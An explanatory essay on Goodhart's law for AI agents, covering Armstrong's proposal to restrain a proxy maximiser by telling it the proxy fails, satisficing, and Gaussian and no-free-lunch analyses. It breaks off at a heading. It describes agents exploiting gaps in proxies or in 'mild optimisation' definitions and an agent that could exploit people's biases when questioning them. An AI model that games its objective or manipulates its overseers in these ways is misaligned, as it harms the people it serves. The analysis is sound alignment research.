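# Goodhart's law and satisficing limits on a proxy objective

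## What do proxy, true objective and satisficing mean?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once someone uses it as a target. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start from this line in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

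*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a standard example from banking. A regulator requires banks to hold 3% capital reserves, defined in some exact way. Accountants then rearrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the reserve figure becomes a worse guide to which banks are sound.

Designers of artificial agents face a purer form of the regulator's problem. They cannot write down everything they want, so they give the agent something measurable to pursue instead. If they know the measure is imperfect, they may also try to restrain the agent by warning it that the measure fails at the extremes, limiting the score it may reach, or keeping it near behaviour they already know. Judging how much safety these steps add requires a few defined terms.

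### The nail factory

In *All I know is Goodhart*, a short online forum post, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines an agent in charge of a nail factory. The owners want nails, but the agent counts straight pieces of metal, which are easier to recognise.

The true objective, U, is a function that values each outcome according to what the designers want. In this factory, it is the number of true nails. The proxy, V, is the measurable stand-in for U that the agent receives, here the number of straight pieces of metal. The error, W, is the difference U − V. Every nail is a straight piece of metal, but many straight pieces of metal are not nails, so W is zero or negative here. The agent knows V but not W, so it does not know U.

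An agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to act in every situation it might meet. Because the world is uncertain, a policy can lead to a range of outcomes, so U, V and W "at a policy" mean expected values. For example, a policy with an even chance of yielding 900 or 100 nails has a U of 500. The default policy is a harmless point of reference, such as doing nothing or leaving the factory as it is. The proxy maximiser is the policy with the highest expected V.

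The subtraction in U − V assumes that U and V are measured on a common scale. Doubling every value of U would change W but not the designers' preferences, since they would still rank all outcomes in the same order. Armstrong therefore treats U and V as fixed numerical functions on a common scale. This scale is obvious for nails and pieces of metal, but it has to be chosen when comparing human welfare with a survey score.

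One commenter on the post made the deeper objection that nobody observes U directly, only measurements of it. He could rate a finite set of paintings for beauty, but the ratings would only be a measurement of his sense of beauty. This is right, and it is a good reason to expect that W will be hard to learn. But W is still well defined. It is a way to track what the agent is missing, and none of the arguments that use it require anyone to have computed it.

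### Two claims under one name

People use "Goodhart's law" for two different claims, and Armstrong's post separates them.

The weaker claim is that the proxy differs from the goal, so W is not zero everywhere. An agent that maximises V will then usually miss the policy that is best for U. The stronger claim is that maximising V gives a lower U than the default policy does, so the designers would have done better to leave the agent switched off.

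In the nail factory the stronger claim is plausible. A weak agent makes a few more nails along with a few more rods. A powerful one takes over more and more of the world's metal, drops the steps that turn a rod into a nail because they add nothing to its count, and V climbs while U collapses. To see that the weaker claim does not imply the stronger, Armstrong reverses the sign of the error and considers an owner whose true objective is V − W. That works out as 2V − U, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Some invented figures show the contrast:

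| Policy | V (metal pieces) | U (true nails) | W = U − V | Mirror objective, 2V − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the factory alone | 1,000 | 950 | −50 | 1,050 |
| Maximise V | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The proxy is off by the same amount in both cases, 50 pieces at the default policy and a million at the proxy maximiser. Maximising the proxy ruins the owner who wants nails but delights the owner with the mirror objective, although another policy would have served the second owner even better. Nobody has the mirror objective, which would be a strange thing to want. Armstrong's point is that when people invoke Goodhart's law, they usually have in mind goals like the nail owner's. That assumption is a substantive belief about what people value, and it does not follow from V being inexact.

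Other writers draw finer distinctions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the proxy and the goal lose their correlation among the highest-scoring outcomes but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. Their strong case requires the expected goal to sink to its lowest possible value as the proxy is pushed up without limit. An agent could leave its designers much worse off than the default policy without meeting that definition, so their "strong" case differs from the stronger claim in Armstrong's post.

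### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms by which a proxy that looked fine can go wrong under optimization pressure. Two involve someone intervening in the system. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the measure. The other two require only selection for a high score, and they matter most for an agent that searches for policies with high V.

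Regressional Goodhart is the milder form. Selecting for high V selects partly for high U and partly for lucky error. In Arbital's auction example, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus random noise. No individual bid is biased, but the winning bid is very likely an overbid. If the noise is simplified to a coin toss, each bid is either $8 or $12. With five bidders, the winner pays $12 unless all five bid low, which happens on average once in 32 auctions. The item is still worth $10, so when the winner pays $12, V is 12, U is 10 and W is −2 in the notation above. Choosing the largest V makes a negative W this likely.

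All the options in the auction had the same true value, so nobody could have chosen better. Suppose instead that U varies between options, the noise is independent of U, and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions of the same width. An option that scores 20 points above average on V then has an expected U only 10 points above average, half what the chooser expected. She has still made the best available choice, because in this simple model a higher V always goes with a higher expected U. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but in this form it supports only the weaker claim.

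Extremal Goodhart can produce the stronger one. Worlds in which V takes an extreme value may differ in kind from the ordinary worlds in which people observed V and U moving together. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the observed relationship can fail there. The observers may have fitted a rule that was too simple but held well enough over the range they saw, or they may have learned the right rule for that range, but a different rule applies beyond it.

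Another commenter on Armstrong's post gave a small example of the second route. Two goods, x and y, draw on the same pool of resources, so x + y cannot exceed 20. The true objective is U = x + 2y. But y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that y matters, so the agent's proxy is V = x.

- At the start x is 2 and y is 10, which gives V = 2 and U = 22.
- The agent raises x to 10. There is slack in the pool, y stays at 10, and U rises to 30.
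- The pool is now used up. Every further unit of x costs a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so U falls by 1 each time V rises by 1.
- At the maximum x is 20 and y is 0. V has reached 20 and U has dropped to 20, below where it began.

Up to V = 10, each extra point of V brought exactly one extra point of U, so an observer could have found no fault in the proxy and no sign of the turn. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this lack of warning as the frightening feature of extremal Goodhart, since tests under weak optimisation may show no fault.

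*New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introducing Manheim and Garrabrant's work, uses basketball to illustrate two forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional example, height helps in basketball, but the player the post considers the best of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

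### Satisficing, floors and caps

If maximizing V causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to aim for less than the maximum. This is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for a different problem.

Simon was describing how people and firms decide. Classical theory assumed that a decision-maker knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank them all on one consistent scale. Simon thought no one facing a complicated choice does this. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so he takes any offer at or above it and refuses any below. Simon agreed that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational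 Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the general procedure. The decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, searches, and stops at the first alternative that meets it. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. The meaning of satisficing has hardly changed since. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, still defines it as a search for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimising.

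Simon's satisficer limits how much he searches and calculates. He has little reason to distrust his measure, because the seller wants money and the offers are in money. The same lecture separately describes how people with limited minds use proxies, replacing abstract goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can observe. The proposal for artificial agents combines the two ideas. The agent has a tangible subgoal, V, and settles for a good enough amount of it, in the hope that this will avoid harming U. Simon's argument was not meant to support that hope, so it needs a separate argument.

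"Good enough" can be defined by a floor, which is the lowest acceptable value of V, or a cap, which is the highest permitted value. The seller's $15,000 is a floor. From here on, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any policy whose V is good enough. If there is only a floor and at least one policy meets it, the policy that maximises the proxy is also acceptable. Simon's seller stops at the first acceptable offer because of how he searches, but the floor itself would also allow him to accept the highest price in town. In the example of the two goods, a floor of 5 on V admits every policy from V = 5 up to the ruinous V = 20, whereas a cap of 10 admits only policies below the turn.

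The distinction is easy to lose because some formal work uses a floor on the proxy to represent optimisation pressure rather than restraint. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a regulator who permits only states where the proxy is at or above some threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi model increasingly strong optimisation by raising such a threshold without limit. The effect of a floor therefore depends largely on how high it is and on what else narrows the choice.

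### Mutual information

A restriction can protect U only if it is related to U. Mutual information measures how strongly two quantities are related, as the average number of bits of information that learning one gives about the other.

Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight. The uncertainty about how it fell is one bit, the same as for any yes-or-no question with even odds. If a friend looks at the coin and truthfully reports how it fell, her report removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between the report and the coin is one bit. If she looks at a different coin by mistake, her report removes none of the uncertainty, and the mutual information between her report and the first coin is zero. If she looks at the right coin but gets it wrong at random one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

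The general formula follows the same steps. The uncertainty in a quantity X, called its entropy and written H(X), is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), with the sum running over the possible values of X. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty in X that remains, on average, after learning Y. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The formula gives the same result if X and Y are swapped. It also follows that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry at most one bit of information about anything.

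Mutual information is always between two specific quantities. The friend's report on the wrong coin was perfectly informative about that coin. Similarly, a fact about W at one policy may be very informative about W at that policy but uninformative about W at another, so "the agent has information about the error" is incomplete unless it specifies which policy's error.

### Three kinds of restriction

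A restriction is any rule or piece of knowledge that narrows the set of policies the agent might choose. Three kinds have received most of the attention.

The first is knowledge that the proxy fails. In Armstrong's own proposal, the designers tell the agent that maximising V would turn out badly, and the agent discards every candidate for W that conflicts with this. The second is a limit on the proxy score, which can be a cap, a floor or both. The third is closeness to familiar behaviour. The designers start from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to policies that people already know, and keep the agent from departing far from it. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of those policies.

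Arbital discusses ideas related to the last two under the names "mild optimisation" and "conservative strategies". It cautions that somebody has to define "mild" and "conservative", and that an agent searching hard for high V is liable to find any gap in the definition, much as the accountants found the gap in the definition of capital reserves.

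## Can an agent restrain itself by knowing that its proxy fails?

Designers can tell an agent that its proxy fails without knowing what is wrong with the proxy. They also don't need a number, as they would to set a cap, or a record of familiar behaviour, as they would to keep the agent close to it. In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argued that ordinary maximisation of expected utility can work well if the designers build in everything they know and everything they are unsure of. *All I know is Goodhart* tries this idea in the case where the designers know only that Goodhart's law applies.

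### A prior with no opinion about the error

The agent has to maximise U = V + W. It knows V but has only a prior over W. Armstrong assumes that this prior is symmetric, meaning that the agent considers each candidate W exactly as likely as −W. In the nail factory, the agent considers the owner who wants nails and the owner with the mirror objective, 2V − U, equally likely.

The expected error is then zero at every policy. At the proxy maximiser, for instance, W is −1,000,000 for the nail owner and +1,000,000 for the mirror owner, so the two cancel. Their U values are 0 and 2,000,000, which average to 1,000,000, the value of V. Every other candidate has a partner that cancels it in the same way. Expected U therefore equals V at every policy. However unsure the agent is about W, it picks the proxy maximiser, as it would if the proxy were perfect.

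This result does not require exact symmetry. An agent that expected an error of −50 for every policy would make the same choice, because subtracting 50 from every score doesn't change the ranking. To change the agent's behaviour, the designers have to give it a reason to expect a worse error for some policies than for others.

### Adding one fact

Armstrong now adds the stronger claim about Goodhart's law, that the default policy is better for U than the proxy maximiser. Write π₀ for the default policy and π* for the proxy maximiser. The fact is

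U(π₀) > U(π*).

Replacing U with V + W on both sides gives

V(π₀) + W(π₀) > V(π*) + W(π*),

and moving the W terms to the left and the V terms to the right gives

W(π₀) − W(π*) > V(π*) − V(π₀).

The right-hand side, which Armstrong calls C, is the proxy maximiser's lead in V. The agent can calculate C because it knows V, and C cannot be negative because no policy has a higher V than π*. The left-hand side contains only the unknown error. So the default's error must exceed the proxy maximiser's error by more than C, and the agent can discard every candidate W that does not meet this condition.

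In the nail factory, C is 1,000,000 − 1,000, or 999,000. The nail owner's error is −50 at the default and −1,000,000 at the proxy maximiser. The difference is 999,950, which exceeds C, so this owner passes. The mirror owner's errors are +50 and +1,000,000, a difference of −999,950, so this owner fails. The prior did not distinguish between the two owners, but the new fact rules out the mirror owner. It also rules out the owner for whom the proxy is perfect, since an error of zero everywhere gives a difference of zero.

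Nothing in V implies this fact, so the designers have to supply it. One reader took the post to mean that Goodhart's law guarantees it. A reply in the thread said that it holds for the kind of things humans typically care about, but not for utility functions in general, and that this is the extra information. Another commenter thought it held more widely, because people fit a proxy in one environment, hard optimisation changes that environment, and a world that already scores unusually well on U has more ways to get worse than better. On this view, the fact should be least reliable when the world is already in a bad state, because there is then little to lose.

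### Why the restriction is a half-space

Each candidate W can be drawn as a point, with one coordinate for its value at each policy. If there were only two policies, the candidates could be plotted on a plane, with the error at the default on the horizontal axis and the error at the proxy maximiser on the vertical axis. The candidates for which the first error minus the second equals C form a straight line, and those that pass the test lie on one side of it. With more policies, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it divides. Because it is flat, any weighted average of two errors that pass the test also passes it.

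The surviving candidates for the error W hold at most half the probability. Reversing the sign of W also reverses the sign of W(π₀) − W(π*). If that difference is above C for some candidate, it is below −C for the candidate's negative, which therefore fails. So each survivor is paired with an equally likely candidate that fails. When C is above zero, both candidates in a pair fail if their differences lie between −C and C. If the prior gives such pairs any weight, the survivors hold less than half the probability.

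A small invented case shows what the agent does next. Suppose the default has a V of 10 and the proxy maximiser a V of 20, so C is 10. The error at each policy is −12, 0 or 12, with equal odds and independently of the other, which makes nine equally likely combinations. Three of them pass:

- 0 at the default and −12 at the proxy maximiser
- 12 at the default and 0 at the proxy maximiser
- 12 at the default and −12 at the proxy maximiser

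Over these three, the error averages 8 at the default and −8 at the proxy maximiser. Adding these averages to V gives the default a score of 18 and the proxy maximiser 12. Before the agent learned the fact, their scores were 10 and 20.

In general, the agent now maximises V + W′, where W′ is the probability-weighted average of the surviving errors. Every surviving error has a difference above C, so W′ does too and cannot be zero everywhere. V + W′ is therefore higher at the default than at the proxy maximiser. The agent will not choose the proxy maximiser, whatever symmetric prior it started with, as long as some error survives.

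### Do more capable agents face a stronger restriction?

Armstrong points out that a more powerful agent can push V higher, which raises C and leaves fewer possible errors. The most powerful agents would then face the strongest restrictions, which is a welcome reversal of the usual worry. The invented case behaves this way if the agent becomes able to reach a higher V while the possible errors stay the same:

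| V at the proxy maximiser | Lead over the default, C | Surviving combinations | Default's V + W′ | Proxy maximiser's V + W′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 3 of 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 of 9 | 22 | 18 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 of 9 | none | none |

The last row shows that a true fact can contradict the agent's prior. No combination allows a difference above 24, so if the agent can reach a V of 40, the fact its designers told it rules out every candidate.

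A prior that allows larger errors avoids the contradiction but weakens the claim. Suppose the difference W(π₀) − W(π*) follows a normal distribution centred on zero. If C equals one standard deviation, about 16% of the probability survives, and if C equals two, about 2% does. But a more capable agent's proxy maximiser is a more unusual policy, so a sensible prior would allow more uncertainty about its error. If the standard deviation doubles whenever C doubles, the surviving share stays at 16%. The restriction tightens only when the lead in V grows faster than the agent's uncertainty about the error.

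For weak agents, the problem is that the fact may be false. An agent that can only run the nail factory slightly better will make more nails by maximising V, so its owners would be wrong to tell it that the default is preferable. Armstrong suggests extending the effect to limited agents by defining π* as a miraculous policy under which everything goes unexpectedly well for the agent. The owners could then truthfully say that a million pieces of metal would be a disaster. But the agent could never have produced a million pieces, so the warning helps only if the agent's prior connects that disaster to policies it can carry out.

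### What the fact leaves open

Armstrong claims that even this seemingly trivial fact "dramatically reduces the effect of Goodhart's law". He also concedes that the agent will need other information to converge on a good U. The concession seems to matter more than the claim, because the fact guarantees only that the agent will avoid the very worst policy, and it can still do a great deal of damage with another.

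The commenter who proposed the two-goods example, in which U = x + 2y, V = x, and x + y cannot exceed 20, used it to make a similar point. He argued that even an agent that knew the general form of U and of the limit could not tell when to stop raising x. It should not raise x at all if x + y has already reached the limit, but it should keep raising x indefinitely if resources are unlimited or if y is worth less than x.

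Armstrong's fact is more useful here than the commenter allowed. It rules out an unlimited pool and a less valuable y, because in both cases raising x as far as possible beats the default. But it doesn't determine how much y there was at the start, which nobody had noticed. The best stopping point is V = 10 if y began at 10, but if y began at 18, the pool was already full and the agent should stay at V = 2. An agent that gives these two cases equal odds calculates an expected U of 30 at every V from 2 to 10, so it has no reason to prefer any of these values. It does learn not to go past 10, but only because it also knows the shape of U and the size of the pool.

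*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on limits to optimisation by general-purpose AI, is more pessimistic. It argues that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. An agent in that position is confident that its proxy fails somewhere but does not know where.

The correction also gives the agent a new target, V + W′, which it can calculate and will maximise just as hard as it would have maximised V. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a June 2019 critique of Armstrong's general approach, questions why this should be safe. Averaging many roughly correct objectives produces another roughly correct objective, so if maximising one of them is dangerous, maximising the average should be too. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but the essay treats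 this as a difference of degree.

One objection in the same critique is that the method relies on the true objective being among the agent's candidates. Armstrong agreed in the comments that this is necessary, but answered that his own research defines human preferences through a constructive process, so the correct ones are among the candidates by definition. He returned to averaging over objectives in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), but the simplest case does not include that process. It allows any symmetric prior, which can easily leave out the true objective.

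### Can anyone know W?

The commenter who said that nobody observes U directly was also arguing against the restriction. He doubted that anyone could tell from his ratings of paintings alone precisely how far an agent's idea of beauty was from his own, and he therefore expected Goodhart's law to be extremely robust.

Armstrong replied that even with a stated sense of beauty, knowing that "this measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances" is much better than nothing, and that people probably know quite a bit more. This answer is reasonable because the restriction requires only one comparison, not a measurement of U at any policy. A gallery owner with no formula for beauty can still say she would rather keep her collection than replace it with whatever image scores highest.

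The objection has more force against the other information that Armstrong hoped to add later. Manheim noted in the same thread that repeated questions can change a person's answers, and that an agent which chooses the questions may exploit the person's biases. The owners of the nail factory can avoid this problem with their one fact by supplying it before the agent asks them anything, but the agent may distort their answers if it has to learn the rest of U by questioning them.

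### Expectations and the plane

Another commenter doubted the geometry, arguing that the plane divides the space of expectations rather than the space of functions. His reason was that W assigns a value to each possible history of the world, while the inequality concerns expected values under two policies.

Armstrong answered, correctly, that taking an expectation keeps the surface flat. Suppose the proxy maximiser leads to history A nine times in ten and otherwise to history B. Then W(π*) is 0.9 W(A) + 0.1 W(B), a weighted sum of W's values. The default's error is also a weighted sum, so the test still compares a weighted sum with a fixed number, which defines a hyperplane in the space of functions. The commenter was right that the fact concerns averages, so the proxy maximiser might still turn out well in some histories.

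His worry about what such knowledge can achieve came from the optimizer's curse, which is the winning bidder's problem in the auction example. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the curse affects anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. In simple cases, this shrinks each estimate towards a prior guess, and shrinks noisier estimates more. If two options have estimates of 3 and 2, a prior guess of zero and equal noise, both estimates might shrink by half, to 1.5 and 1, and the first option still ranks higher. If the first estimate is noisier and shrinks to 0.75 instead, the second option ranks higher. The commenter concluded that when the uncertainty is the same for every option, the correction cannot lead the agent to a better option than the one that maximises the proxy.

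That is true of a correction that treats all policies alike. Armstrong acknowledged the connection with the optimizer's curse, but his fact concerns two particular policies and shifts their scores by different amounts, enough to reverse their order. Its effect on the score of any third policy depends on how the prior relates the error in that score to the errors in the first two. Another commenter objected that for a generic W there would be little mutual information between these errors.

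## Why does one known failure say little about other policies?

Armstrong's fact compares the default policy with the proxy maximiser, but an agent with many options may choose neither. The commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* who raised mutual information thought that, without further assumptions about W, the agent could infer very little about its other policies from this fact.

If W could be any function at all, its value at one policy gives no information about its value at another (their mutual information is zero). A capable agent also usually has many ways to get close to the highest possible V, so it drops the proxy maximiser and finds "a very different policy" that still scores very high "in some very Goodharty way".

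Suppose the proxy maximiser in the nail factory turns the world's ore into straight rods, and the owners tell the agent that this would be worse than leaving the factory alone. An agent that doesn't know how its errors are related may then start cutting the world's wire fences into straight lengths, which yields almost as many pieces of metal but still no nails.

As someone replied, a single bit of information is of little use, but the number of bits is only part of the problem. If errors at different policies were unrelated, the agent would learn nothing about the fences even if the owners told it the exact error at both policies.

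### The Gaussian case

The objection becomes exact if the errors at all policies follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, which is one of the symmetric priors Armstrong allows. D is the default's error minus the proxy maximiser's error, and s is the standard deviation of D. The fact then becomes D > C, where C is still the proxy maximiser's lead in V.

The agent first works out how large D is likely to be, given that it exceeds C. Dividing by s turns D into a standard normal variable, and the condition becomes that this variable exceeds C/s. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. The average of a standard normal variable over the values above x is

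h(x) = φ(x) / (1 − Φ(x)).

The numerator is the integral of zφ(z) from x upwards, which equals φ(x) because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z). The denominator is the probability that z exceeds x. Statisticians call h the hazard rate of the normal distribution. Multiplying by s returns the result to the original scale, so the expected value of D is s × h(C/s).

The agent then has to get from D to the error at some policy π. When two quantities are jointly normal, one of them always splits into a multiple of the other plus an independent remainder:

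W(π) = [Cov(W(π), D) / s²] × D + remainder.

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The remainder has a mean of zero, and learning about D does not change that. Substituting the expected value of D gives

E[W(π) | D > C] = [Cov(W(π), D) / s] × h(C/s).

The hazard rate and s are the same for every policy, so only the covariance determines how much the agent revises its estimate for a particular policy. It equals W(π)'s covariance with the default's error minus W(π)'s covariance with the proxy maximiser's error. If W(π) is independent of both errors, the agent doesn't revise its estimate at all, however surprising the fact was.

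### A worked example

For example, suppose three policies have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The default has a V of 0, the proxy maximiser has a V of 3, and a third policy, the runner-up, has a V of 2.9.

C is 3. D is the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is 2 and s is about 1.41. C/s is therefore about 2.12, where the hazard rate is about 2.48. The default's error has a covariance of 1 with D, so its expected value becomes 2.48/1.41, or about 1.75. The proxy maximiser's error has a covariance of −1 with D, so its expected value falls by the same amount.

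| Policy | V | Expected W, given the fact | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Proxy maximiser | 3 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| Runner-up | 2.9 | 0 | 2.90 |

The default now ranks above the proxy maximiser, as Armstrong intended. But the agent chooses the runner-up, which has about 97% of the maximum V and whose score has not changed. The agent had given the fact a probability of only about 1.7%, yet learning it changed only the scores of the two policies in the comparison.

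Greater capability makes this worse. Suppose a stronger agent can reach a V of 6, with a runner-up at 5.9 and errors of the same size as before. The default's expected U rises to about 3.15 and the proxy maximiser's falls to about 2.85, while the runner-up's stays at 5.90. The runner-up's lead over the default therefore grows from 1.15 to 2.75. Armstrong was right that a more powerful agent can discard more candidates for W, but the discarded candidates are wrong about the proxy maximiser, which the agent was not going to choose anyway.

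### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose the runner-up's error has correlation ρ with the proxy maximiser's error but is still independent of the default's. The runner-up's error then has covariance −ρ with D, so the runner-up's expected U is 2.90 − 1.75ρ. The default's expected U stays at 1.75. Two jointly normal quantities with correlation ρ have mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

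| Correlation between the errors at the runner-up and the proxy maximiser | Mutual information between those errors, in bits | Runner-up's expected U | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.20 | 4.48 | Runner-up |
| 0 | 0 | 2.90 | Runner-up |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 2.02 | Runner-up |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.50 | Default |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.32 | Default |

The switch comes at a correlation of about 0.65, or 0.4 bits, which is strong but plausible for two policies that fail in the same way. For the stronger agent with a runner-up at 5.9, it comes at about 0.87, or 1.0 bits. The threshold would stay at 0.65 if the agent's possible errors grew in proportion to its reach, but if their size is fixed, it rises towards 1 as the agent improves.

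The commenter was right that some mutual information is necessary, but the top and bottom rows show that it isn't sufficient. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 give the same mutual information, yet with a negative correlation, learning that the proxy maximiser fails makes the agent favour the runner-up even more.

Information can also be wasted when no correlation is negative. Suppose the runner-up's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy maximiser's error and also 0.6 with the default's. Knowing both of those errors would give the agent about 0.92 bits of information about the runner-up's error, more than twice the 0.4 bits that were enough before. But the two covariances cancel in D, so learning the fact leaves the runner-up's score at 2.90. In this model, comparing two policies gives no information about an error that affects both equally.

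With more than one runner-up, the agent can choose one whose error is less correlated with the proxy maximiser's. Suppose it has a thousand policies with a V of 2.9, and for 999 of them the error has a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy maximiser's. Knowing that the maximiser fails lowers their expected U to 1.32, so the agent rejects them. If the last policy's error is unrelated to the others', its expected U is still 2.90 and the agent picks it. So even if most high-scoring policies resemble the known failure, an agent searching hard will find the one that doesn't, which is worrying because its designers haven't considered anything like that policy.

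### Is the agent wrong to choose the runner-up?

If the errors are independent, as the agent believes, the runner-up has an expected U of 2.90 and the default has 1.75, so choosing the runner-up is reasonable. Designers who shared the agent's beliefs would want it to make the same choice. A disaster at the proxy maximiser would be bad luck specific to that policy, and would give the agent no reason to avoid other policies with similar scores.

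The choice looks wrong because of information outside the model. The owners of the nail factory know that the rods are worthless to them because the agent never finished them into nails, and that the same is true of the fence wire. So they believe that the two errors are strongly related, but they have given the agent a prior that leaves this belief out. I think this is the most useful reading of the objection. It shows that Armstrong's single fact has little effect by itself, and that the result depends mostly on the prior to which the designers add it.

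Under a different prior, the same fact can rule out every policy with a higher V than the default. Suppose the agent believes that the error at every policy is V times an unknown number b, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The default has a V of 0, so its error and its U are both 0. The proxy maximiser has a V of 3, so it is worse than the default only if b is below −1. But then U, which is (1 + b) × V, is negative for every policy with a V above 0, including the rods and the fences, so the agent stays with the default.

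That prior can also be badly wrong, because designers can treat too many policies as related as well as too few. In the two-goods example, U rises by 8 before it starts to fall. If an agent assumed a constant slope from the starting point and learned that the far end is worse than the start, it would conclude that every step in that direction does harm and miss the gain of 8.

Another reader of the post asked where any such prior would come from. The reader thought that an agent that knows only V cannot estimate probabilities for W unless somebody gives it deeper knowledge of U that the proxy does not contain. Leaving the estimate to the agent would make the problem harder, because the agent would have to make its own assumptions about U, and these would probably be unjustified. The symmetry of Armstrong's prior does not determine how the errors at different policies are related.

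### The no-free-lunch theorems

The same point holds for search algorithms, without normal distributions. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered algorithms that look for good values of an unknown function, which assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points. An algorithm uses all the points and values it has seen so far to pick the next point, and never returns to an old one. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions, by any measure of performance based on the values they find.

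The proof works by counting functions. For any given value, the same number of functions assign it to each point an algorithm could check first, so the first choice makes no difference. Once the algorithm has seen some values, it can rule out the functions that don't match them. The remaining functions still take every possible combination of values at the unvisited points, in equal numbers, so the next choice makes no difference either.

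Suppose each of three policies has an error of −1 or +1, which gives eight possible error functions. If an agent checks two policies and finds −1 both times, two functions remain, one with −1 at the last policy and one with +1. The odds for the last policy are therefore even, and they would be the same if the agent had found +1 both times. Wolpert and Macready conclude that an algorithm that climbs towards high values does no better on average than one that descends towards low values. Likewise, an agent that avoids the neighbours of known failures does no better on average than one that seeks them out.

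The theorem applies here to W rather than to U. The agent knows V, so it has good reason to expect a higher U from a policy with a higher V. But it cannot learn about one error from another, so it still ranks every policy outside the comparison by V.

The result holds for an average over all functions with equal weight. Wolpert and Macready note that it also holds if the value at each point is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The independent errors in the worked example fit this description once they are rounded to finitely many values.

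The natural objection is that real errors are nothing like this. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all algorithms perform equally if and only if every function has the same probability as each function made by shuffling its values among the points. A prior picked at random has zero probability of meeting this condition. Assuming that neighbouring points never differ by the largest possible amount is enough to violate it, because some shuffles would put the highest and lowest values next to each other.

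The condition is even rarer when choices are continuous. An agent that can set a furnace to any temperature, for example, has infinitely many policies, each with close neighbours. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that, under a mild technical assumption, the no-free-lunch result then holds only in a few special models, where the problem is essentially discrete or the function is constant.

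So the commenter's case of a completely generic W is extreme, and I doubt that any designer believes in it. But this helps Armstrong's restriction less than one might hope. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert accepts that the real distribution over problems is not uniform, but replies that this alone does not favour any algorithm over another. To favour one, we have to know how the distribution departs from uniformity. If we average over all possible distributions instead of all possible functions, the algorithms again perform equally well.

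Suppose the agent is certain that the runner-up's error is strongly correlated with the proxy maximiser's, but thinks correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 are equally likely. The runner-up's expected U would be 1.32 in the first case and 4.48 in the second. These average to 2.90, the same as when the errors were independent, so the agent makes the same choice as before even though it is now sure the errors are related.

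Wolpert and Macready describe the designers' mistake almost exactly. If a practitioner knows something about a problem but does not build it into the algorithm, the prior is "effectively uniform" and the algorithm is not guaranteed to work. The nail owners know that rods and fence wire fail for the same reason, but this knowledge does not help them unless they build it into the algorithm.

People may find it hard to state the assumptions that let them generalize from one policy's failure to another's. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a scientist chooses between prediction methods by testing them on held-out data. Without some assumption about the world, choosing the method that does worst on the test is as justified as choosing the one that does best. Nobody chooses the worst, so scientists evidently share a prior under which past success is a guide to future success. Yet Wolpert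 says that this prior is quite difficult to express mathematically, and that nobody debates it. "Similar policies fail in similar ways" seems to me the same sort of belief, since most people would accept it at once but few could say which policies count as similar.

### Excluding failures one at a time

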